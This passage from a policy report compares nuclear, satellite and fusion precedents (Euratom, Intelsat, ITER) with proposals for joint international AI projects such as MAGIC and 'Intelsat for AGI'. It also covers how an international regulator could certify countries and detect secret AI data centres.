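Part of the 1946 plan survived in Western Europe. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom in 1957. Under its treaty, Euratom legally owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in its members' civil programmes, although the companies that hold the material can use it freely. Euratom's own inspectors work alongside the IAEA's. Its safeguards do not cover material for military use, so France could build nuclear weapons while a member.

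Urenco is closer to a joint project. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together and share the business of enriching uranium. A committee of the three governments still supervises the technology, and Urenco has become one of the world's main suppliers of enriched uranium.

It also suffered one of the worst leaks in nuclear history. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, copied centrifuge designs and took them home. Pakistan used them in its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan still needed years to build a working plant from the stolen designs, whereas someone who stole an AI model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips.

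The partners in both institutions were already allies or had close economic ties, so neither shows that rivals would share ownership of a technology with military uses.

### How the leading powers limited one another

Comprehensive safeguards apply to countries that have no nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers in the NPT are exempt, and the IAEA does not count American or Chinese warheads. Each of the five has a voluntary agreement with the agency, under which it chooses which civil facilities to offer for inspection, and the agency inspects only some of those.

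The IAEA's exemption for nuclear-weapon states is the part of the nuclear system that matters most for AI, because an AI agency that copied it would inspect the rest of the world and miss the American and Chinese companies that do almost all frontier development.

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own arsenals through separate treaties, without an international agency. Their first agreement on long-range missiles came in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, which fits Zaidi and Dafoe's point about equality. Each side verified the agreement with spy satellites and promised not to interfere with the other's. The two governments did not agree to regular inspections on each other's soil until 1987, in a treaty that eliminated 2,692 missiles. Under that treaty, inspectors from each country also kept watch outside one of the other's missile factories.

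These treaties worked well for years, but they were fragile. The last one, New START, limited the US and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons. It has long argued that the United States and Russia should first reduce their much larger arsenals. If China took the same view of compute, it would expect the United States to cut first.

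### Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China

China changed its nuclear behaviour while working with American scientists. When it tested its first bomb in 1964, it dismissed a test-ban treaty as a fraud meant to protect other countries' nuclear monopoly, and it later supplied nuclear technology to countries without IAEA safeguards. In The Foreign Service Journal, Yanliang Pan traces how this changed after President Nixon visited in 1972.

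The exchanges began with basic physics. Chinese scientists visited American laboratories from 1973 and got help in designing a particle accelerator. A formal science agreement followed in 1979, and cooperation spread to fusion, reactor safety and the control of nuclear material. American weapons scientists visited nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, including its test site. Their knowledge of the tunnels there later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese bombs.

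China joined the IAEA in 1984, accepted voluntary safeguards on some civil facilities and joined the NPT in 1992. It also stopped its unsafeguarded nuclear exports. Pan credits American encouragement and technical help for much of this. After a Chinese state company sold centrifuge parts to Pakistan in the 1990s, Washington demanded that China strengthen its export controls before American companies could sell it nuclear technology. China did so and eventually bought American reactors.

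This comes closest to a case of scientific cooperation leading a rival to accept rules. However, the rules mostly concerned China's exports, and China got reactors in return, so trade may have mattered more than trust between scientists. The exchanges gave Americans unusual access to Chinese weapons sites, but China never agreed to regular inspections there.

The cooperation also proved easy to reverse. In 2018 the United States severely restricted civil nuclear exports to China, citing technology theft and the risk of military use. The restrictions ended a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's nuclear company, to build an experimental reactor in China. The export controls that China created under American pressure remain in place, and Beijing now uses them to threaten the United States with restrictions on rare earths.

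## What would a joint international AI project look like?

Most designs for a joint AI project would unite the United States with its allies, or Europe with a few close partners, and offer China a minor role or none. The main exception is MAGIC, the laboratory that would hold a world monopoly, which both the United States and China might sponsor.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposed a multinational laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any useful mental work as well as people can. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led project named after the organization that built the first worldwide satellite network. *Building CERN for AI*, written by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) for the Centre for Future Generations,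 a Brussels think tank, sets out a design for a European laboratory. The AI Safety Project proposed by Ho and colleagues would do only safety research.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | CERN for AI (European plan) | AI Safety Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that joins the ban | The United States and eight allies as founders; others can buy shares | EU and neighbouring countries, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Probably the US, Britain and AI companies first, then many countries |
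| China | Possible sponsor | Invited, but not as a founder | Not among the planned members | Possibly later |
| Only lawful developer? | Yes, above a compute limit | Yes for its members, above a much higher limit | No | No |
| Who holds the model weights | The project, at an isolated site | The founders, each with an encrypted part | The project, which publishes the less dangerous ones | The companies |
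| Votes | Not specified | 52 per cent for the United States | Partly weighted by investment | Not specified |
| Who benefits | All members, equitably | Investors, plus countries that keep to the rules | Mainly European companies, researchers and public services | Everyone, through published safety research |

### MAGIC

Countries that joined MAGIC would order their cloud computing companies to block any training run above a fixed amount of compute, and would check that other members did the same. They would also keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to export chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement.

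Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, which is now very low. An H100 chip can do about a thousand trillion operations a second, and might average 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, Huawei's data centre in Horinger would reach the limit in about nine hours and Colossus 2 in about half an hour. A company with only 1,000 of these chips would reach it in a month. Hausenloy and colleagues expected most AI work, such as reading medical images or detecting fraud, to continue as before. But they wanted to lower the limit as programmers learned to do more with the same compute, so the ban would eventually affect many developers far from the frontier.

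MAGIC's scientists would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and look for designs whose limits they could prove. They would build stronger models only if they found such designs, and would otherwise stop and wait for better ideas. A company can't easily work this way, because safer designs may be slower or weaker and its customers can switch to a competitor. A world monopoly could take its time, which is the best argument for having one. However, Hausenloy and colleagues admit there is little evidence so far that the safer designs would work.

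The laboratory would be in a neutral country, such as Singapore, and would have no connection to the internet. Its staff would undergo strict background checks and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Only selected scientists could work on the most advanced systems, but any country could join the ban and share the benefits, which would probably begin with scientific and medical discoveries.

The proposal has no voting rules, and Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately left aside whether governments would accept the ban. These are serious gaps. Whoever controlled the votes in a project with a monopoly on advanced AI would control the technology, so no government could sensibly join without knowing the voting rules.

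### How the real Intelsat shared power

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites but trailed the Soviet Union in the wider space race. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements that founded Intelsat.

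Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's voting rules. Each country's votes depended on its share of long-distance telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. The rules also guaranteed that the US share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes, so it had to persuade some of the Europeans. On budgets, contracts and launches, that figure fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days, exactly the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia, so Europe could not block these decisions indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

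Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had obtained favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, the US share of the votes could not exceed 40 per cent, and COMSAT gradually gave up managing the system. Competition from other satellites and from fibre-optic cables eventually weakened Intelsat, and it became a private company in 2001.

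Forethought thinks Intelsat, the international communications satellite project, is a useful alternative to the usual models for an AGI project, CERN and the Manhattan Project. AGI would probably be a mainly commercial technology with great strategic importance, as communications satellites were, whereas CERN does pure science and the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Intelsat is also an example of a leading power choosing to share control. The United States had the money and technology to build the satellite network alone, but it wanted allies and developing countries to accept the result.

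The United States wanted Intelsat, the international satellite communications organization, largely because of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. American officials hoped for a propaganda victory, and they kept the negotiations out of the United Nations partly because they feared that Soviet diplomats would delay them. In 1971 the Soviet Union set up a competing system, Intersputnik. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that allies can share a valuable technology, but not that rivals can.

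### Intelsat for AGI

The nine founders of the AI version would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan is also important to that supply, but Forethought left it out to make it easier for China to join. China could become an ordinary member, but Forethought assumed that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

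The United States would own 52 per cent of the project and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that kept to the rules, and the remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other governments and to companies. Votes would be proportional to ownership, except that companies would have none. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what goals to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

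The requirement that five other founders agree to major decisions is an important safeguard. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds, and could take major decisions alone without this requirement. Forethought's draft treaty omits it.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models. Members would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MAGIC's limit. On the same assumptions as before, Colossus 2 would reach this limit in about three weeks, and Horinger would take about a year. The limit would therefore affect American companies much more than Chinese ones at present.

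Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Every founder would have a switch that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless at least six of the nine founders agreed. Forethought isn't sure that this is technically possible.

The main benefit would be time, because a project with a large lead could slow down when the work became dangerous, or pause for a few months. The United States would also share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. Its allies would gain influence over a technology that the United States might otherwise control alone. They have some bargaining power, since the Netherlands, for example, could threaten to withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips.

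Countries that stayed outside the project but stopped their own frontier training would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse to trade in AI with anyone who continued frontier training outside the project.

Forethought supports the plan only tentatively. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), it describes the research as unfinished and does not expect to continue it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also includes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies among its four institutions.

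### CERN for AI

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different projects. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has in mind an international laboratory where the world's best scientists would "do the final steps" towards AGI together, with advice from philosophers, economists and others. He described it at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if all the other leading companies agreed to one, and he replied, "I think so."

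*Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reprints these remarks from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright, who comments that the promise is easy to make because nobody expects the other companies to agree. Hassabis said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the rest of the world accepted at least some minimum standards. The laboratory he describes would thus need China's cooperation and rules for everyone outside it. That makes it closer to MAGIC than to CERN, which has no power to stop other people from doing physics.

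The European plan has no such rules. Petropoulos and colleagues want Europe to have its own trustworthy general-purpose AI and a stronger technology industry. Their laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. It would spend at least a quarter of its resources on basic research, such as studying what happens inside a model.

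They argue that Europe's existing programmes are too small and scattered. The EU limits computing investment in each of its "AI factories" to €400 million, enough to buy and connect about 5,000 top chips, while OpenAI and others were building clusters of more than 100,000. A joint laboratory would let European countries buy one large cluster instead of many small ones.

Each member country would have one representative on the board, and companies could only advise the board. Full members could see the most sensitive research, while partial members would pay less and work on safer projects. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models for anyone to use. If later models became too dangerous to publish, it would license their weights to approved companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and let customers use them only through a controlled service.

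European governments have started a similar project on a much smaller scale. The French presidency announced the European Future AI Lab (EFAI) on 2 December 2026 in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Seven countries back the non-profit lab, which will use publicly funded computing time and has €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and expects work to begin in the second quarter of 2027. That funding is roughly a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought necessary. It could pay for useful research, but probably not for models that compete with the best American ones.

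### A project for safety research only

Safety research tends to attract too little money because every developer can benefit from it, whoever pays. Ho and colleagues think a joint project could share the cost and attract scientists who would otherwise work on something else. Trager, Harack and colleagues point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that companies also have little reason to study some of the risks. They add that the results of such research could help an international regulator set its minimum standards.

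The project would make its safety findings public. Members could own its commercially valuable inventions jointly or license them cheaply, which would give governments another reason to join.

The project could take safety researchers away from the companies that need them. Researchers who work beside a model's developers may understand the model better and notice problems earlier. Ho and colleagues suggest that researchers could hold posts at both the project and a company.

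American and Chinese scientists could do much of the research together without exposing either country's best models or its companies' latest secrets. They can test a model for dangerous abilities over an online connection, without having its weights. They need the weights to study its inner workings, but an older model may be good enough. They would still have to keep some results private, because a study of how people could misuse a model can also teach people how to misuse it.

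### Who would control the project?

The most serious objection to a single frontier developer is that it could acquire more power than any government or company has today. If its AI could do most human work, including military planning and scientific research, whoever controlled the project could dominate everyone else. Forethought suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. Under MAGIC's ban, no other developer would have comparable AI to resist it.

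Supporters of a joint project reply that a single government or company might reach the same position with fewer restraints. Forethought argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one democracy, because each member fears the others and will insist on safeguards. This is plausible and a good reason to prefer a joint project to a purely American one.

The safeguards might fail in a crisis, though. A data centre needs the weights in usable form to run a model, so splitting the stored copy may not help if soldiers seize a building where the model is already running. A government that controlled the building might also be able to disconnect the other founders' shutdown switches. Half of the data centres in Forethought's plan would be in the United States.

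Forethought also compares its plan with well-regulated private development, and concentration of power is one of its main worries in that comparison. Competing companies can limit one another's power, but they also race each other. People who fear a catastrophic accident more than a dictatorship will tend to favour a single project, while those more worried about dictatorship will prefer several developers under strict rules.

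### Would it be easier to rob?

A thief who copied MAGIC's weights would have the most advanced AI in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that good security can protect even a very large project, and they cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people. This is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design.

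One isolated laboratory may be easier to guard than several companies that serve millions of customers, but a project gets harder to protect as more countries join. Petropoulos and colleagues would therefore limit sensitive work to trusted members. A project that included both the United States and China could not do this, because each would worry that the other's scientists would use what they learned in a secret programme at home.

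### Would it speed AI up?

Forethought's project would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it worthwhile because a developer far ahead of everyone else could stop when it needed to. However, Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and doubts that governments would easily agree to spend that much on one project, let alone ten times as much.

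A bigger lead would also help only if rivals did not take more risks in response. As in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, greater hostility could cancel the benefit. If nine American-aligned countries announced that they planned to build superintelligence first, China would have a strong reason to hurry.

MAGIC would avoid this by holding its models at existing levels of ability until its scientists could show that they were safe. But its research might speed up other people's work. If the scientists found a way to get the same performance from a much smaller model, someone could apply the method to a large one and make it far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that MAGIC check all results before sharing them, even with member countries.

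### Would companies hand over their work?

Visiting researchers might steal a company's model weights, or learn how to rebuild a model or imitate it by distillation. Ho and colleagues propose that the AI Safety Project restrict membership, divide up sensitive information and give each researcher only the access a study requires. These measures would reduce the risk, but companies could still refuse access, and the project would have no power to compel them.

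Forethought would offer companies money instead. They could win contracts to build the project's models, buy shares in it and work on larger training runs than they could afford alone. Forethought has also considered a narrower ban that would cover only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI's ability to do AI research. Companies would find this much easier to accept than a broader ban, if engineers could separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones.

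MAGIC would offer frontier companies very little. They would lose the right to develop their main product, so governments would have to impose the ban against their wishes. The European laboratory would depend less on companies' secrets because it would train its own models, but it would have to compete with those companies for staff.

### Which designs would end the race?

MAGIC could end the race between the United States and China if both countries joined and the ban worked. The ban would be the main reason the race ended, while the laboratory would give members a share in whatever it achieved. Hassabis's worldwide project could have the same effect if it had similar rules.

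Intelsat for AGI would stop American companies from racing one another at the frontier, which would remove much of the present pressure. Its effect on China is less certain. To join, China would have to accept the project's control over its largest training runs. In return it would get a share of the profits, the right to buy advanced chips and some votes. But even if it bought the whole 23 per cent for sale, it would still lack the one-third of votes needed to block a major decision.

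If China refused to join and continued frontier training, the members would stop trading with it in AI, and the project would become an American-led bloc competing with a Chinese one. Intersputnik, the Soviet-led alternative to Intelsat, stayed small because Soviet satellite technology was behind and most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic. A Chinese alternative to the AI project would be much stronger than Intersputnik was, because China's leading models are only months behind American ones and developers around the world already use them.

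The European CERN for AI would strengthen Europe but would not change the race between the United States and China. Petropoulos and colleagues want to keep sensitive technology away from geopolitical competitors, and their laboratory would put no limits on anyone else. A group of allies can agree faster and share information more freely, as Trager and colleagues note about clubs that set common AI standards. But excluded countries have less reason to respect the group's rules.

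The AI Safety Project would not slow either country down, but it would be the easiest for both the United States and China to join, because neither would have to stop building frontier models or give the other its newest ones.

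## Would ITER's design work for frontier AI?

ITER's rules would work badly for a joint US-China project to build frontier AI. They would work better for a small safety research facility, though such a facility would need few of them.

### How AI differs from fusion

| Feature | Fusion when cooperation began | Frontier AI now | Effect on the case for copying ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Decades away | Companies already sell it | Hurts |
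| Military value | Little, apart from bomb research that stayed secret | High | Hurts |
| Secrecy | Scientists had published openly since 1958 | Companies hide their best methods, but many academics publish | Mostly hurts |
| Ownership | Governments ran the research | Private companies build the models | Hurts |
| Pace | Decades for one machine | Months for one model | Hurts |
| Copying the result | Takes another reactor | Takes a file and enough chips | Hurts |
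| Danger | Mostly local | Possibly worldwide | Helps and hurts |

The biggest difference between fusion and frontier AI is probably commercial value. In 1985 nobody expected to sell fusion electricity soon, so governments gave up little by sharing their results. They also had large costs to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) uses ITER as an example of rivals pooling money for something too expensive to develop alone. American AI companies, by contrast, already build frontier models without Chinese money.

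Fusion scientists could also keep bomb physics out of their shared work, but AI developers can't easily separate civilian from military uses. A model that finds flaws in a company's software may be just as good at finding them in an enemy's.

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle among academics than among companies. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries. China has been the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

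When governments founded ITER, they ran nearly all fusion research, so they could promise to share the results with one another. The US government does not own the models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it would have to buy access to them or require access by law.

ITER's members finished their design in 2001 and are still building essentially the same machine, though even fusion technology has moved on since then. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building a much smaller tokamak called SPARC, with newer superconducting magnets that produce a stronger field. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) gives its expected output as 50 to 100 megawatts of fusion power, more than ten times the heating power. If SPARC works, it will match ITER's tenfold target. An AI project that fixed its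 design in a treaty would fall behind far sooner than ITER has.

A country that copies a model's weights has the finished product, whereas one that knows exactly how ITER works still has to spend years and billions building a reactor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* cites ITER as a case of cooperation between adversaries, but describes a joint US-Chinese AI project as neither feasible nor desirable and mentions the risks of espionage and model theft.

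The danger of AI gives the United States and China a reason to cooperate that fusion never did, since no government joined ITER out of fear of another country's reactor. A disturbed plasma in a tokamak cools and stops fusing within seconds, so the main hazards are tritium and radioactive steel on the site. But a joint AI project could itself cause the catastrophe its members feared. Sastry and colleagues suggest that one project might be easier to make safe than many, if every additional developer faces large safety and security risks at the start. A joint project would have this advantage only if it replaced other developers, and ITER has never tried to replace other fusion projects.

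### What would each side contribute?

If ITER's seven members founded an AI project on the same treaty terms, they would contribute mostly in kind, with chips, buildings, electrical equipment and staff.

In-kind contributions have spread magnet-making skills among ITER's members. If an AI project spread chipmaking skills the same way, it would defeat the purpose of American export controls.

Equal contributions would also be much harder for China to supply. If each country provided half of a computing cluster equivalent to 200,000 H100 chips, China's half would exceed Epoch AI's estimate of the computing power in Huawei's entire Horinger data centre, while the American half would equal about 7 per cent of Colossus 2. The whole cluster would be only about a seventh the size of Colossus 2, and engineers would struggle to train one model across American and Chinese chips because they use different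 software.

The members could instead divide the work by type, with the United States supplying the chips and China the transformers and cooling equipment. Each government would then worry that the other had built a backdoor into the system. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the risks of building shared infrastructure.

The treaty text from the European Commission does not oblige a member to send equipment abroad in breach of its own export laws. The United States could therefore insist on putting its chips in a third country, where Chinese researchers would use them over the internet. Even this might require an American licence under the remote-access rule of November 2026. Washington could exempt the project, but it could withdraw the exemption during the next trade dispute.

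### Who would get the weights?

Under ITER's rules, the project would own the weights of any model it trained. It would have to license them to every member free of charge for research, and each member could sublicense them to researchers in its own territory. The project could never revoke these licences, even after a member left.

Such licences cover designs and methods for a reactor, but for AI they would cover the finished model. A licence to the model is of little use without a copy of its weights, so the United States and China would each get a permanent copy of everything the project built. The treaty would forbid military use, but neither country could check whether the other obeyed.

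The rules for trade secrets are much stricter. If OpenAI lent the project an existing model as a trade secret, the project could use it but would have to keep it confidential. China would have no automatic right to the weights. This would protect OpenAI, but it would also give every member a reason to do its best work at home, where its discoveries would stay secret, and to send the project only what it could safely share.

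The project could avoid some of this by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting members use the models through a controlled service. It would then have to abandon ITER's principle of equal sharing, and its members would have to agree on who controls the computers.

### Could a council keep up?

ITER's Council normally meets twice a year, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 four weeks apart. A member or the Director-General can ask for an extra meeting, so infrequent meetings are a smaller problem than disagreement between members. The dispute over ITER's site stalled the project for eighteen months, longer than the widest gap Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models.

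ITER's members can settle routine business without unanimity, by a vote weighted by contribution. In an AI project, the United States would probably contribute most of the computing power and could expect the most votes. China would have little reason to accept that and would probably demand a veto, and the United States would then want one too.

Requiring a unanimous vote before the project trained a more powerful model could be useful for safety, because either government could veto the training. The veto would not stop companies from training their own models.

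ITER's relationship with the French nuclear regulator is more worth copying. The regulator can halt work without asking the Council, and it has done so. An AI project could accept similar oversight from its host country, provided the host had strong AI safety laws, enough experts to enforce them, and the trust of both Washington and Beijing.

### Half a century from summit to operation

ITER began at the Geneva summit in November 1985, and its members signed the treaty 21 years later. ITER expects to begin full operation with deuterium and tritium in 2039, 33 years after that. At the same pace, an AI project that began with a summit in December 2026 would have a treaty at the end of 2047 and reach full operation around 2080.

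AI companies expect to move much faster. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, a system that can carry out research projects by itself, by March 2028. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Companies that need investors have a reason to sound close to success, but even if OpenAI missed its target by fifteen years, a treaty that took as long to negotiate as ITER's would still be unfinished.

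A joint AI project would not have to be as slow as ITER. Much of ITER's delay came from the American withdrawal, the argument over the site and the difficulty of building a tokamak. A data centre, by contrast, takes only a year or two to build. Governments that wanted to move quickly would do better to copy Intelsat's founders, who started under interim agreements and settled the permanent terms later.

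### Did ITER stop a race in fusion?

ITER's members still compete with each other, and its treaty never required them to stop. They kept their national programmes, and free research licences help them use at home what they learn from ITER. The United States and China are now competing to reach commercial fusion power first.

China's main entry is the Burning Plasma Experimental Superconducting Tokamak, or BEST, in the eastern city of Hefei. Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026) reports that its assembly is more than half complete. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is further along with its machine, SPARC. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) quotes its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, as saying SPARC is "about 80% complete". *Why CFS is confident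 we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), written for the company in August, says SPARC will start operating "in coming months", first in a simple test mode and then at gradually increasing power.

| Machine | Who is building it | Progress | Next goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER | Seven members | Seven of nine core modules in place (November 2026) | Research from 2034, deuterium-tritium operation in 2039 |
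| BEST | China | Assembly more than half complete (October 2026) | Completion by the end of 2027, electricity demonstration around 2030 |
| SPARC | Commonwealth Fusion Systems | About 80 per cent complete (August 2026) | First plasma, then more fusion energy than the heating puts in |

The Chinese dates come from a state newspaper and the American ones from the company, and fusion projects are often late. But either machine could be eight years late and still reach its goal before ITER begins deuterium-tritium operation. Trabish notes that experts disagree more about when fusion will become commercial. So far only the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory, has produced more energy from fusion than it delivered to the fuel.

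The United States is also moving money away from ITER. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Request Narrative Funding by Congressional Control* shows the American contribution falling from $200 million in 2025 to $171 million in 2026, with $77.5 million requested for 2027. ITER took about 30 per cent of the department's fusion budget between 2020 and 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*, and would take about 10 per cent under the new request. The White House's Office of Management and Budget called ITER "overbudget" and proposed spending the savings on domestic fusion. Congress may be more generous to fusion as a whole. Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) reports that a House bill would provide $800 million for fusion, close to the 2026 total of $806 million.

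China seems to spend considerably more public money on fusion. In April 2026 Asia Times reported an estimate that it had spent $6.5 billion since the American laser breakthrough of December 2022, and less cautious estimates of up to $13 billion, or roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a year. The figures may be too high, because they came from Ylli Bajraktari, who runs an American think tank and wants Western governments to take fusion as seriously as China does.

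The United States relies more on private investors. The fusion industry has raised $14.2 billion since 2021 (Marshall, 2026, *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*). Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised $4 billion since it was founded.

Both countries also want to depend less on foreign parts. An adviser at the Department of Energy told Asia Times that the United States would reduce its reliance on Chinese components. By the end of June 2026, Chinese scientists had finished testing a 582-ton magnet that stores three times as much energy as comparable magnets in ITER. The director of the institute that developed it emphasised China's self-reliance (Li and Tao, 2026, *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'*).

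ITER may have helped China catch up in fusion. China joined the project decades after the United States began fusion research, and according to Asia Times, it has absorbed European tokamak technology through ITER and become an important supplier. It is unclear how much this helped, because China was also building its own tokamaks and might have learned the same skills without ITER, though more slowly.

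Governments shared fusion research while profits were far away, and the rivalry grew once investors began to expect commercial reactors. Frontier AI already has customers, so a joint AI project would start in the conditions that are now dividing the partners in fusion. If the project copied ITER's treaty, American and Chinese companies could both learn from it and keep racing each other.

Competition in fusion does little harm, so ITER's members never had much reason to restrain it. The United States and China might accept limits on AI competition, but they would have to write those limits themselves because ITER's treaty contains none.

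### What supporters of the analogy can say

Scientists from rival countries have kept working together on ITER through the collapse of the Soviet Union, the American withdrawal and return, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Monocle's *The nuclear-fusion project proving that multilateral collaboration still works* presents ITER as evidence that countries can still cooperate. In a speech reported by Asia Times, ITER adviser Laban Coblentz described a 2022 visit by Joe Manchin, a US senator who had accused Chinese scientists of stealing from American laboratories. Manchin spoke of a "light at the end of the tunnel" after hearing Mandarin, Russian and English on the site.

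One senator's enthusiasm is weak evidence that shared work changes policy, especially since Washington has been cutting its contribution to ITER. But ITER does show that governments can let their scientists work together even during bitter disputes. American and Chinese AI researchers who knew one another could be very useful in an emergency, when each government would want to know whether an incident was an accident or an attack. Regular meetings might build these relationships without a joint laboratory.

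Supporters can also propose something much narrower than a project to build frontier models. Bucknall and colleagues examined four kinds of joint safety work: verification methods, shared protocols, shared infrastructure, and tests of what models can do. For each, they considered whether cooperation would make AI more powerful, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or create a chance for sabotage. They concluded that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols. For example, a method for measuring how much computing power a training run used probably would not make any model more capable.

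Sharing safety technology with an enemy has a good precedent. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries were safer if neither had an accidental explosion, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

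A facility for verification research could use older chips and small models that anyone can download. It could publish nearly everything, so equal sharing would do little harm. A council that met twice a year would be quick enough. Still, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns that joint safety research could spread technology with military uses. A partner might also hide a flaw in a verification tool to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws.

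They consider shared infrastructure riskier, because a partner could tamper with the computers or use them for something else. A joint AI facility would therefore do better without a common site with jointly owned equipment, the feature that would make it most like ITER. A better model is INTOR, the Cold War design study whose scientists worked mostly in their own countries and met to compare results.

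## What would an international AI regulator do, and could it detect cheating?

An international regulator could probably find a secret data centre with 10,000 or more AI chips, using methods governments already have. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would be much harder to find, and it could still exceed the limit in the strictest proposals within about a month.

Three detailed designs give the regulator very different jobs. It would certify countries' laws in the first, build up to inspecting data centres in the second, and stop all frontier training in the third.

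### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum safety standards and certify each country that had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so the organization would rarely need to enter a company's data centre.

Civil aviation already works this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it cannot ground planes. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country does not meet international standards. China and the European Union have similar policies. An airline that wants to fly to the biggest markets therefore needs a competent regulator at home.

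For AI, certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Normally, when a country breaks an agreement, the others must decide to punish it, and each hopes another will bear the cost. Under this rule, every member's laws would already require the punishment, and a government would have to take deliberate steps to avoid imposing it.

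To earn a certificate, a country might have to license three things:

- frontier models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, whose developers would describe the training method, data and hardware in advance;
- the companies that train them;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips, which would account for every chip they bought and turn away unlicensed developers.

Small countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them.

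Similar bodies have a good record. Trager and colleagues note that the world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of the improvement. The record of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is more telling. In 2022, 76 per cent of countries complied with its recommendations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier.

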